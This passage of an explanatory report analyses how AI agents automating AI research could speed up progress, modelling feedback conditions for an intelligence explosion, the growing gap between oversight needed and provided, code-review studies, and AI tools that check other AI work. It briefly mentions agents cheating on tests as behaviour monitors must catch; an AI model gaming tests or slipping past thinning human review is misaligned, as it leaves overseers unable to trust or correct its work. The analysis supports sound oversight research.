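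In the apple-picking model, a better agent can reach higher branches, so a new model could restart progress where more copies of the old one had stalled. Extra chips wouldn't have restarted progress for these agents. But NanoGPT experiments need unusually little compute, with training runs that take less than two minutes. METR notes that testing a pretraining method on the largest models can cost millions of dollars, so a company working at that scale might run out of compute while its agents still have many ideas left to test.

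## How the four inputs set the speed of the loop

### One project from start to finish

As an invented example, suppose a research project takes 100 units of a team's time. Agents make the coding ten times faster. They also make the experiments 1.2 times faster by stopping hopeless runs early, but the chips run no faster.

| Step | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 4 |
| Experiments | 30 | 25 |
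| Checking | 20 | 20 |
| Deciding what to do | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 59 |

The project now goes 1.7 times faster. Coding has gone from the longest step to the shortest, so better coding agents could save at most another 4 units, while halving the experiment time would save 12.5.

Each of the four inputs could change these numbers. If agents couldn't work alone for long, they would spend much of the coding step waiting for help. If their code were unreliable enough to need twice as much checking, the project would take 79 units, and the speed-up would fall to less than 1.3 times. If the team ran every experiment twice to check its results, one run after the other, the project would take 84 units. With enough chips to do both runs at once, the project would still take about 59 units.

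Checking used to take a fifth of the project and now takes a third. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic in the same way, and that the company considers this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

Before automation, a team that stopped checking entirely would have finished 1.25 times faster. With agents, it finishes 1.5 times faster (39 units instead of 59). Automation therefore gives teams a stronger incentive to skip checks, even if they care about checking as much as before.

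Cutting checks also leads to more failed projects. Suppose the team must repeat the whole project whenever it misses a fault. Without agents, skipping the checks then saves time only if fewer than one project in five fails this way. With agents, the threshold rises to about one in three. This calculation assumes that the team finds the fault by the end of the project. If a false result goes into the successor model, other people lose the time, and the team that skipped the checks may never find out.

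### Why full automation might not cause an explosion

Making a project 1.7 times faster is a one-off gain. The loop accelerates only if each gain makes the next one come sooner. I. J. Good thought this acceleration was certain once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities.

The argument leaves out that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to make AI twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

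If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though AI does all the research. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

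Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

A forecast of full automation is therefore different from a forecast of acceleration, and someone could consistently think full automation likely and a large acceleration unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one forecast of each kind. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

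### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The toy model starts with AI doing all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of it.

Let A be the efficiency of a company's algorithms, which doubles when the company can train an equally good model with half the compute. Let R be research effort, which combines people, agents and experiments. In a simple version of the model,

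new progress per year = R^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps, and φ (phi) sets how past progress affects new progress. The growth rate is new progress divided by A, or R^λ × A^(φ − 1). If φ is below 1, as it is in industries from farming to semiconductors, the growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort R rises too, so those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

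In AI, progress itself can raise research effort, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with the research. Suppose a 1% gain in A raises capability by c%, and a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by e%. A 1% gain in A then raises new progress by λ × e × c per cent through the extra effort, and by φ per cent directly. The growth rate rises if these add up to more than 1%:

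λ × e × c + φ > 1

Subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives

λ/(1 − φ) × e × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. The second, e, is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third, c, is how strongly capability responds to algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs. If it is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if it is below 1, growth gradually slows.

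The four inputs to the loop mostly affect e. A more capable model adds more to research effort if it can work alone for longer, if its code needs less repair and if its experiments give valid results. It adds less if the team has too few chips to run those experiments. Because the factors multiply, a very low e would keep the product below 1 even if the other two were high.

### What the current numbers suggest

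Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research from past growth. If algorithms improve at a steady rate, R^λ must grow as fast as A^(1 − φ), so the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became three times as efficient every year. Research staff and chips also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

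They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model scores about 6.5 points higher if its training uses 2.7 times as much compute. They assume that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient would have the same effect, so the third factor is 6.5.

With those two values, the product exceeds 1 if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so the loop can sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

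Nobody has measured that, so Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff were claiming a fourfold productivity gain. That is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

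Even 9% is probably too high. It comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort, so making people four times as productive wouldn't quadruple that effort. The two figures also aren't strictly comparable, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview and not Opus 4.8.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was growing. If, for example, the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had added the whole fourfold gain, the recent response would be 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain were only twofold but still came entirely from the last eight points, the recent response would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, but no public data show how far it has risen.

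The estimate of the return to research could also be wrong. In 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that algorithms were improving tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, so the claimed 9% would be enough. But companies' use of research agents has risen sharply, so research effort may have more than tripled. That would lower the return and raise the threshold.

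The current evidence leans against self-sustaining acceleration, but reasonable changes to the inputs could reverse that result. Two of the paper's economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

A second method gives a much lower estimate of e. If a company divides its research budget well, 1% more agents should raise research effort by 1% multiplied by the agents' share of that budget. Work by Villalobos and Atkinson from 2023 implies that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15% to 30% more agents. If agents took up 10% of the research budget, one point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For one point to add 15%, agents would have to take up at least half of the budget.

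The estimates behind this method are old, and no company publishes the agents' share of its budget. A company that has been slow to adopt agents might also get more from them than that share suggests. But the method gives a reason to expect e to rise, since companies are using more of their compute for agents.

### What Anthropic's automation index adds

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for tracking AI development. According to one of them, the R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of research work in August 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time.

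The index measures who does the work, which is only indirectly related to how fast research goes. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none, research would go 1.35 times faster by Amdahl's law. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could also be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads, and some of that work may be work nobody would have done before.

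Anthropic intends the measure to show how close the industry is to a model that builds its successor on its own. But even if all the work reached the top level of the scale, progress could slow, as in the first version of Eth and Davidson's toy model.

Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's data suggests a weaker loop. If success rates on real research tasks stayed flat while the models improved, e could be close to zero. But the tasks were also getting harder, so agents could have been contributing more even with a flat success rate.

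### The more favourable case

Eth and Davidson reach a more favourable result partly because they consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. If algorithms then become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. As long as experiments don't slow them down, research effort doubles too. The second and third factors in Cunningham and colleagues' condition then multiply to at least 1, and the outcome depends on the return to research.

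Eth and Davidson call this return r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers needed triples with each software doubling, and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

Epoch AI's central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and gains from better prompts and tools. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made past progress with a growing supply of chips, but the scenario holds that supply fixed.

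The final range extends well below and well above 1, and both adjustments are judgement calls. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is reasonably likely but say nobody can be confident either way.

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson expect full automation to provide as much research labour as millions of excellent human researchers. They guess that this would cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

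### Whether data would run out

AI systems also need training data, and the supply of good human data is limited. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this limit would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

The essay treats the amount of data as a minor problem. When algorithms become more efficient, a model can reach the same ability with less data and less compute, and researchers can reuse data in many experiments.

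Quality is a more serious problem. Companies pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, or they train models to rebuild software that people have already written. Once AI is better than the best experts, people will have no better examples to give it, and it will have to produce its own.

AI systems may also have difficulty with new methods. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because they have read a vast number of human-written explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, no such material would exist. AI could therefore match human researchers when using methods it learned from people but fall behind them when using its own inventions.

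Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling in the accelerating toy model took 50% longer, successive doublings would take 3 months, 2.25 months and about 1.7 months, so progress would still speed up. The author would be surprised if data problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

That conclusion depends on the extra difficulty staying roughly constant. If it grew by a third with each doubling, every doubling in the toy model would take as long as the last, and the acceleration would disappear. One reason to expect the opposite, according to the essay, is that AI researchers would have a strong incentive to invent methods that learn from fewer examples. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

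Data problems may do more to delay full automation in the first place. Companies have many examples of code, but few records of how skilled researchers choose a question or decide to abandon one. If training on some research tasks doesn't help much with others, companies may have to create training data for each part of the research process.

Forethought also accepts that an explosion could fail for lack of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help only in larger training runs. If algorithms would have improved half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half its estimated value. For image recognition, that would reduce r from 1.4 to 0.7, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

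### Acceleration that stays narrow or runs out

Cunningham and colleagues also consider splitting capability, so far treated as a single number, into two kinds. Narrow capability is the ability to find better algorithms, and broad capability is the ability to do the many other things people would pay for. Only narrow capability has to improve for the loop to keep going.

AI could therefore keep improving at software, mathematics and making training cheaper while progressing slowly at work that is harder to score. This is plausible because agents do best where a program can check the result. But the gap may not last, because a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

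Acceleration could also stop after a short spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training takes 55% of its original compute, which makes it 1.8 times as efficient overall. If AI makes the process a hundred times as efficient, the overall gain is 1.98 times, and it can never exceed 2. Progress might meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while, but then the other process would use nearly all of the remaining compute, and further improvements to the first would barely reduce the total.

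Some algorithms are also near a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that share. An accurate measurement of acceleration this year would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration will continue next year, unless it also showed which parts of the process AI was improving.

Money creates another feedback loop. More capable models bring in more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for chips and data that make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening inside AI companies. This loop could accelerate progress even if research feedback alone were too weak to do so. But it is slower than research feedback because it depends on sales to customers and on construction, and it would weaken if AI improved only at things that customers don't pay for. Local opposition can also interrupt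 it. In the United States, such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How review and delay affect the loop

Burtsev derives a similar condition in a form that makes it easier to see what happens when people check the work:

R = χa/σ

The letters have new meanings here. R is how much further gain each unit of gain produces, so small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of the improvement were lost. χ (chi) is the share of the improvement that reaches the successor model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. τ (tau) is a separate quantity, the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research.

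Feedback can speed up progress even when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative runs, R never reaches 1, but AI still reaches the first milestone in about 21 years instead of 24. Gains that spread between companies can also raise their combined R above 1. Suppose one unit of gain at either of two companies produces 0.8 units of further gain there and 0.3 at the other. Neither would sustain growth alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

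R also tends to fall as researchers use up the opportunities in their current approach, because this raises σ. A period of self-amplifying progress can therefore end without anyone intervening, although a major discovery could start another.

Once research is fast enough for the delay to be the limit, the growth rate of gains is

ln R / τ

which means that a small gain is multiplied by R once every τ. If R is 1.5 and the delay is eight months, the gain grows 1.5 times every eight months, or about 1.8 times a year.

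*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme forecasts, in which progress shoots towards infinity at a fixed date, require the time around the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the accelerating toy model, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then 1.1, and keep getting shorter. If each successor needed a month to train, no doubling could take less than a month, and there would be no explosion in eight months. There would still be ten doublings in the first year, or about a thousandfold improvement.

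Eth and Davidson think companies could keep shortening training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. But training is only part of the delay, since staff also have to test the successor and decide whether it is safe to use.

Human review affects both χ and τ. Burtsev lists it among the things that can limit χ, because reviewers may not keep up as agents produce more, and good improvements then wait or get dropped. Review also adds to τ, which is the whole delay from an improvement to its effect on later research. But it can also raise χ by catching improvements that rest on a bug or a false result. These don't help the successor, and catching them leaves room for ones that do.

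Suppose, with invented numbers, that a/σ is 2. With careful review, 75% of the potential gain reaches the successor and a cycle takes eight months, so R is 1.5 and a gain grows about 1.8 times in a year. Without review, a cycle takes six months, but more of the changes are faulty. If the share that reaches the successor falls to 70%, R is 1.4 and a gain grows almost twofold in a year, slightly faster than with review. If the share falls to 60%, R is 1.2 and a gain grows only 1.4 times in a year, slower than with review. If it falls below 50%, R is below 1 and gains shrink with each cycle.

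These figures apply when research is so fast that the delay sets the pace. When research is slow, the delay hardly matters, and the growth rate depends mainly on how far R is above 1. Reducing the share from 75% to 70% would then slow the growth of gains by about a fifth, and the shorter cycle would offset little of that. The same cut in review can therefore slow the loop when research is slow and speed it up when research is fast.

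## Oversight demand, oversight capacity and the gap between them

A company can sometimes speed up the AI research loop by cutting review. Whether that is safe depends on how much checking the research needs and how much people do.

### What the oversight gap measures

Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight the research process needs (oversight demand) from how much a company could provide (oversight capacity) and how much it does provide. Capacity includes people with the right expertise, their time, and tools such as monitoring software. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight provided, so unused capacity doesn't narrow it.

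Suppose a week's research needs 100 hours of checking. The staff have time to do 80 hours but do only 50, so the gap is 50 hours. They could close 30 hours of the gap with the time they already have. The company needs more reviewers or better tools only for the other 20.

Chan and colleagues give cost and negligence as reasons why a company might not use all its oversight capacity. Another reason is the incentive to skip checks, which grows as agents speed up the rest of a project. Hours are also only a rough measure of oversight. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a change and approves it without understanding it uses up capacity but provides almost no oversight.

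Demand for oversight is hard to quantify because people disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore examine whether demand is rising or falling, not its absolute level. That is enough to tell whether a gap is growing, but not how large it is or whether it was acceptable to begin with.

Automation can narrow the gap between oversight demand and capacity by freeing researchers' time for checking, although they may use that time to advance capabilities instead, which creates more to check. AI tools can also do some of the checking, and each piece of work will need less checking if agents eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Agents leave logs, written reasoning and a record of the model's internal activity. A company can monitor everything an agent does, which would be neither practical nor acceptable with human staff.

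Chan and colleagues compare this to the move from assembly code, which spells out each step for the processor, to higher-level programming languages. Programmers no longer write those steps themselves, and they can build more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. The comparison is encouraging, but it depends on reliable translation. Compilers, the programs that translate higher-level code, follow fixed rules and rarely introduce bugs, whereas an agent often has to guess what a vague request means.

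Automation can also widen the gap. Agents may produce results that people struggle to understand, such as ones that rely on new mathematics. A company that needs fewer researchers may keep fewer people who can check the work. Faster progress makes each decision more consequential, since the next model could improve on its predecessor by much more than new models do today. If only a few people run the research, society may have little oversight of it even if those people understand it perfectly.

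### How each input changes the demand

Greater autonomy length means fewer checks, but each one covers more work. In the earlier 40-hour project, lengthening the agent's stretches of work from half an hour to three hours cut the number of checks from 80 to 13. Mistakes also go unnoticed for longer. If a mistake is equally likely at any point in a stretch, the agent does an average of 15 minutes' worth of human work after it in the short stretches and 90 minutes' worth in the long ones. The reviewer must then work out which of the later steps depended on the mistake. Total checking time could go up or down, but more of it has to come from people who can follow a large piece of work from beginning to end.

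More reliable code needs less repair, but it can also make reviewers less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect and reviewers catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. Better agents then cut the number of defects to 10. A reviewer who checks 16 changes a day now gets a defective one about every six days, instead of more than one a day. If the reviewer's attention slips and the share caught falls to 30%, 7 defects get through, which is still well below the original 20.

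That improvement could disappear in two ways. If the company also makes eight times as many changes, 56 defects get through in the time that 20 used to. Or if defects only halve, to 50, and reviewers catch half of them, 25 get through. More reliable code reduces the need for oversight only if defects fall faster than reviewers' attention does and the company doesn't cancel out the gain by making more changes.

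When experiments may not be valid, the team needs experts, not routine reviewers, to check them. A competent programmer can confirm that a script runs and follows its instructions, but only someone who knows the research question can notice that the baseline is implausibly weak or that the data can't answer the question.

A team can have enough reviewing time in total and still be short of expert time. Suppose it produces 95 routine changes a day that take 15 minutes each to check, and 5 experiments that each take an expert two hours. That is about 34 hours of checking. Ten reviewers with four hours a day each have 40 hours, which is enough in total. But if only two of them can judge the experiments, the team has 8 hours of expert time for 10 hours of expert work.

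If a company doubles its chips and uses them to run twice as many agents and experiments, it has about twice as much work to check and the same staff to check it. Demand for oversight grows less if the company uses the extra chips to repeat experiments, because repeats expose lucky results without human judgement. The company can also use the extra chips to run AI reviewers.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

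In an example with invented numbers, the same ten reviewers need 15 minutes for each change and together can review 160 changes a day. The team produces 100 changes a day at first, but its output doubles every four months.

Output passes 160 in a little under three months, but delays become serious before that. Changes don't arrive evenly, and some take longer to review than others. A reviewer with free time can catch up after a busy morning, while one who is nearly always busy can't. If each reviewer has a separate queue, and both arrivals and review times vary randomly, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

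wait = review time × u/(1 − u)

Here u is the share of reviewers' time in use. The table shows the wait if output stayed at each level long enough for the queues to settle.

| Time since start | Changes a day | Reviewing time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 100 | 63% | 25 minutes |
| 1 month | 119 | 74% | 43 minutes |
| 2 months | 141 | 88% | 1.9 hours |
| 2.5 months | 154 | 96% | 6.7 hours |

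Output grows by about half, but the wait becomes 16 times longer. The waits count only reviewing hours, so 6.7 hours is more than a day and a half for people who review for four hours a day. If any reviewer could take any change, the waits would be much shorter, but they would still rise steeply, from half a minute to 36 minutes. Real teams are somewhere between these two cases, because many changes have to wait for someone who knows that part of the code.

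Once output passes 160 changes a day, the backlog grows every day. After a year, the team produces 800 changes a day. The reviewers can give each change three minutes, or they can review a fifth of the changes properly and leave the rest unreviewed. If they choose that fifth at random, they will catch at most about a fifth of the defects. Choosing the riskiest changes would work better, but requires a way to identify them.

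Hiring doesn't solve the problem for long. The team would need 50 reviewers after one year and 400 after two. Doubling the number of reviewers, or halving the time each review takes, delays the shortfall by only four months.

A four-month doubling time is fast compared with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024, which works out at a doubling roughly every eight months. At that slower rate, the ten reviewers would have enough time to review changes for more than five months, and after a year they would still have eight and a half minutes for each change. At either rate, they would eventually run short of time unless changes came to need less review.

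*Queue & AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of this at a software company. The first quarterly report after the company adopts AI shows more code and more completed tasks, but six months later review queues are longer and incidents are up.

A team could also limit how much work it accepts for review. *the final bottleneck*, an essay by a software developer, gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. A limit keeps the work within the reviewers' capacity, but the team gives up some of the speed that agents made possible, which would be a hard choice for an AI company competing with others.

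### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use, and by the end of the study about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

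By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company handled this mostly by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

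| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the work. The total number of pull requests had tripled. The number that got written comments from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

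Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review, so people weren't singling out AI-written code for less review. But the labeled pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after their first human review.

Reviewing didn't get faster either. Before the increase, 90% of pull requests with written comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

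He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which suggests that they were busier but weren't spending more of their time on repairs. He et al. also call the share of pull requests that the company merged "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%.

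One explanation is that much of the lost human review wasn't needed. Even before the change, about half of all pull requests received only a silent approval, and AI reviewers may have replaced some of the rest well enough. Another is that defects got through unnoticed, since a team undoes a change only after someone finds a fault in it, and fewer people were looking. He et al. say they can't rule out costs to quality, because their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The study is good evidence that people checked a smaller share of the work, but it can't show how much the oversight gap grew, because nobody measured how much checking each change needed.

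### Hundreds of companies that moved people into review

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton found a different response in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. They used data from Jellyfish, which tracks engineering teams' work, to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes an earlier version, whose data ended in March 2026 according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

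| After a firm adopts agents | Earlier version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Time to merge (earlier) or approval (November) | +49% | +56% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +14%, borderline |

Both versions are consistent with review having become the bottleneck. In the earlier version, the average time to review and merge a pull request rose from about 7 days to 10.5. In the November version, pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 59% longer. Demirer and colleagues also attributed the gap between code written and software released to human bottlenecks.

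The earlier version concluded that constraints later in the process absorbed the productivity gains, but the November version suggests that some of the gains get through. Although the rise in finished tasks is uncertain and much smaller than the rise in pull requests, a company that finishes 14% more work has gained something, even with a long queue.

The results also suggest that overloaded reviewers don't just approve code with little scrutiny. Woodruff had argued that they do, two days before he wrote about the study, but he withdrew the claim. Reviewers left more comments on each change, and according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), the share of pull requests they sent back for corrections nearly doubled in the earlier version. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. The extra corrections suggest that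 agents' code needed more work, but also that reviewers were catching many of its problems.

Firms shifted labour from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% and review labour rose by 43%. Since lines of code rose by 44%, human review per line barely changed. This is a rough comparison between two separate estimates, and it assumes that agents' lines are no harder to check than people's. But it suggests that oversight capacity kept up with the volume of code at the typical firm in the data.

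The contrast with the company in He and colleagues' study probably has more to do with the volume of pull requests than with attitudes to review. The company's pool of reviewers grew by 50%, close to the 43% rise in review labour in the Harvard data. But its pull requests tripled, while those at the firms in the Harvard data rose by about a third. If so, a company can protect human review by moving people into it when output rises moderately, but not when output rises very sharply. Two datasets with different measures can't prove this, and Woodruff notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be unusually disciplined.

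Agents' code doesn't always take longer to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that maintainers of public projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's. The study suggests the agents' changes may have been smaller and more focused. Four of the five agents it covered still got more comments per pull request than people did, so the faster merges don't necessarily mean nobody read the code.

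Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 58% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%. Woodruff worries about how managers will respond to numbers like these. They could pay for better tests and smaller changes, which make review faster, or they could let software approve more changes automatically. Approval times would fall in both cases, so a manager who looked only at those times couldn't tell whether anyone still understood the code.

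### Who still understands the code

In the Harvard data, people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews. Capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of a system and on how many hours they have. A new employee adds hours immediately but may take months to learn the code well enough to spot a subtle fault.

People learn a codebase largely by writing it and reading other people's changes, but agents now do much of the writing. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled, so reviewers weren't learning much more about the code from the extra volume. If this continued long enough, a company could keep all its reviewers and still lose the capacity to oversee its own systems. None of these studies ran long enough to show whether that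 happens.

The person who submits a change may not understand it well either. Participants in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said they were less confident that colleagues understood their own code when they knew AI had written much of it. They had also seen unsupervised junior engineers go further with unsuitable solutions. Usually, the author of a change can explain it to the reviewer, so at least two people understand it. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the only person who understands it, and if the reviewer approves it without comment, it may be that nobody does.

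*On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source pull requests that people had written with AI. About two thirds came from people who owned none of the project's code. Maintainers approved these AI-assisted contributions faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership than when they came from core members. For pull requests written without AI, the pattern was reversed. Less experienced contributors may have been using AI for small, safe tasks, which would make the lighter review reasonable, but the study didn't establish what tasks they took on.

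Somebody has to understand a program well enough to know what to test, but overseeing it doesn't require understanding every line. Sumner, for example, relied on tests to find most of the faults in the Bun rewrite.

### How closely ordinary software resembles AI research

The company He and colleagues studied resembles an AI company in that its engineers could use as much AI as they liked and AI wrote most of its code. He and colleagues regard its productivity gains as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, but AI companies may well see larger gains. They have early access to the best models, and OpenAI's research agents already run for more hours than its people work.

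The biggest difference is that customers complain when a website breaks, so flat bug reports are at least some evidence that a software firm's code still works. No customer reports a silent bug in a training script, so an AI company could have flat bug reports and few reverts while false results accumulated in its research.

A pull request also gives software teams an obvious point at which to review work, but one-off experiment scripts are often never submitted in one. Another team may use such a script's result to decide what goes into the next model without ever seeing the code. Studies of pull requests can't measure how much of this work people check.

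On the other hand, AI companies employ many people who are unusually good at judging models' work, and the companies can build their own tools for checking it. They also have a strong commercial reason to catch false results, since basing a training run on them wastes a lot of compute.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the evidence closest to AI research itself. It examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024, before agents were in use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use.

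That difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. Among "fleet operators", the study's term for people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Part of that drop came from changes in which projects were active, since the rate was about 40% in a fixed set of projects. Fleet operators were also skipping review more often than other contributors before they had agents, with a review rate of about 50% in early 2024.

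The number of human comments per thousand lines also fell, which may mean that reviewers were paying less attention, although wordier code would have the same effect. This evidence suggests that most contributors to AI developers' public code still review as they did before, while the people who automate the most review less than they used to. If more researchers start working like the fleet operators, the overall rate of human review could fall quickly. The rate may already be lower in the private code that trains the companies' leading models, or it may be higher, because mistakes there have more serious consequences.

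## How far AI systems can do the overseeing

Less human review does no harm if something else does the same job, and the agents that increase research output can also do more of the reviewing. In the earlier example, the team whose output doubled every four months would have needed 400 human reviewers after two years. It could hardly hire and train that many, but it could run 400 more copies of a model as soon as it had the chips. Chan and colleagues note that automated tools might also do oversight better or more cheaply than people.

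Automated oversight is the use of AI systems to check the work or behaviour of other AI systems. It can mean finding bugs, judging whether research supports its conclusions, or noticing when agents do something nobody wanted, such as cheating on a test. An AI system that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. It's also much easier to confirm a bug than a flaw in reasoning.

### Finding bugs

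In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, a tool it was already using on nearly all of its own pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes how several agents search a change for bugs in parallel, try to confirm what they find, and rank the confirmed bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change.

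The share of Anthropic's pull requests that get substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company began using an AI code review tool. The tool flags issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. Engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

These figures come from the company that sells the tool, and they measure only how much it finds. Anthropic's study of past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, gives a better idea of how much automated review misses. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind those incidents. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

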